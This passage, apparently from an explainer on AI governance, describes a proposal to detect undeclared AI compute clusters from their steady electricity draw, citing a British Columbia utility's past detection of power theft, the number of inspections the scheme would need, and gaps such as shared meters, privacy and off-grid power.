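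Parshall replies that electricity data can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. A cluster of only 16 H100s, with cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a load as steady as a cluster's would be. Parshall concludes that a utility could almost always identify such a cluster if the cluster had its own meter.

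Utilities have detected hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at as many as 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as Parshall's small cluster. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Electricity data can't always reveal a small cluster, because it may share a meter with a much larger user. Parshall estimates that inspectors would have to visit the remaining candidate sites in person. In many scenarios, this would take around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make now. A government that decided to look could afford this, but none currently does it for AI. The plan also depends on a treaty under which companies declare their data centers, and on access to customers' electricity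 data, which may raise privacy objections.

Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid, so this kind of monitoring would have missed Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centers in the world. Its turbines in Southaven could still be counted from the air.
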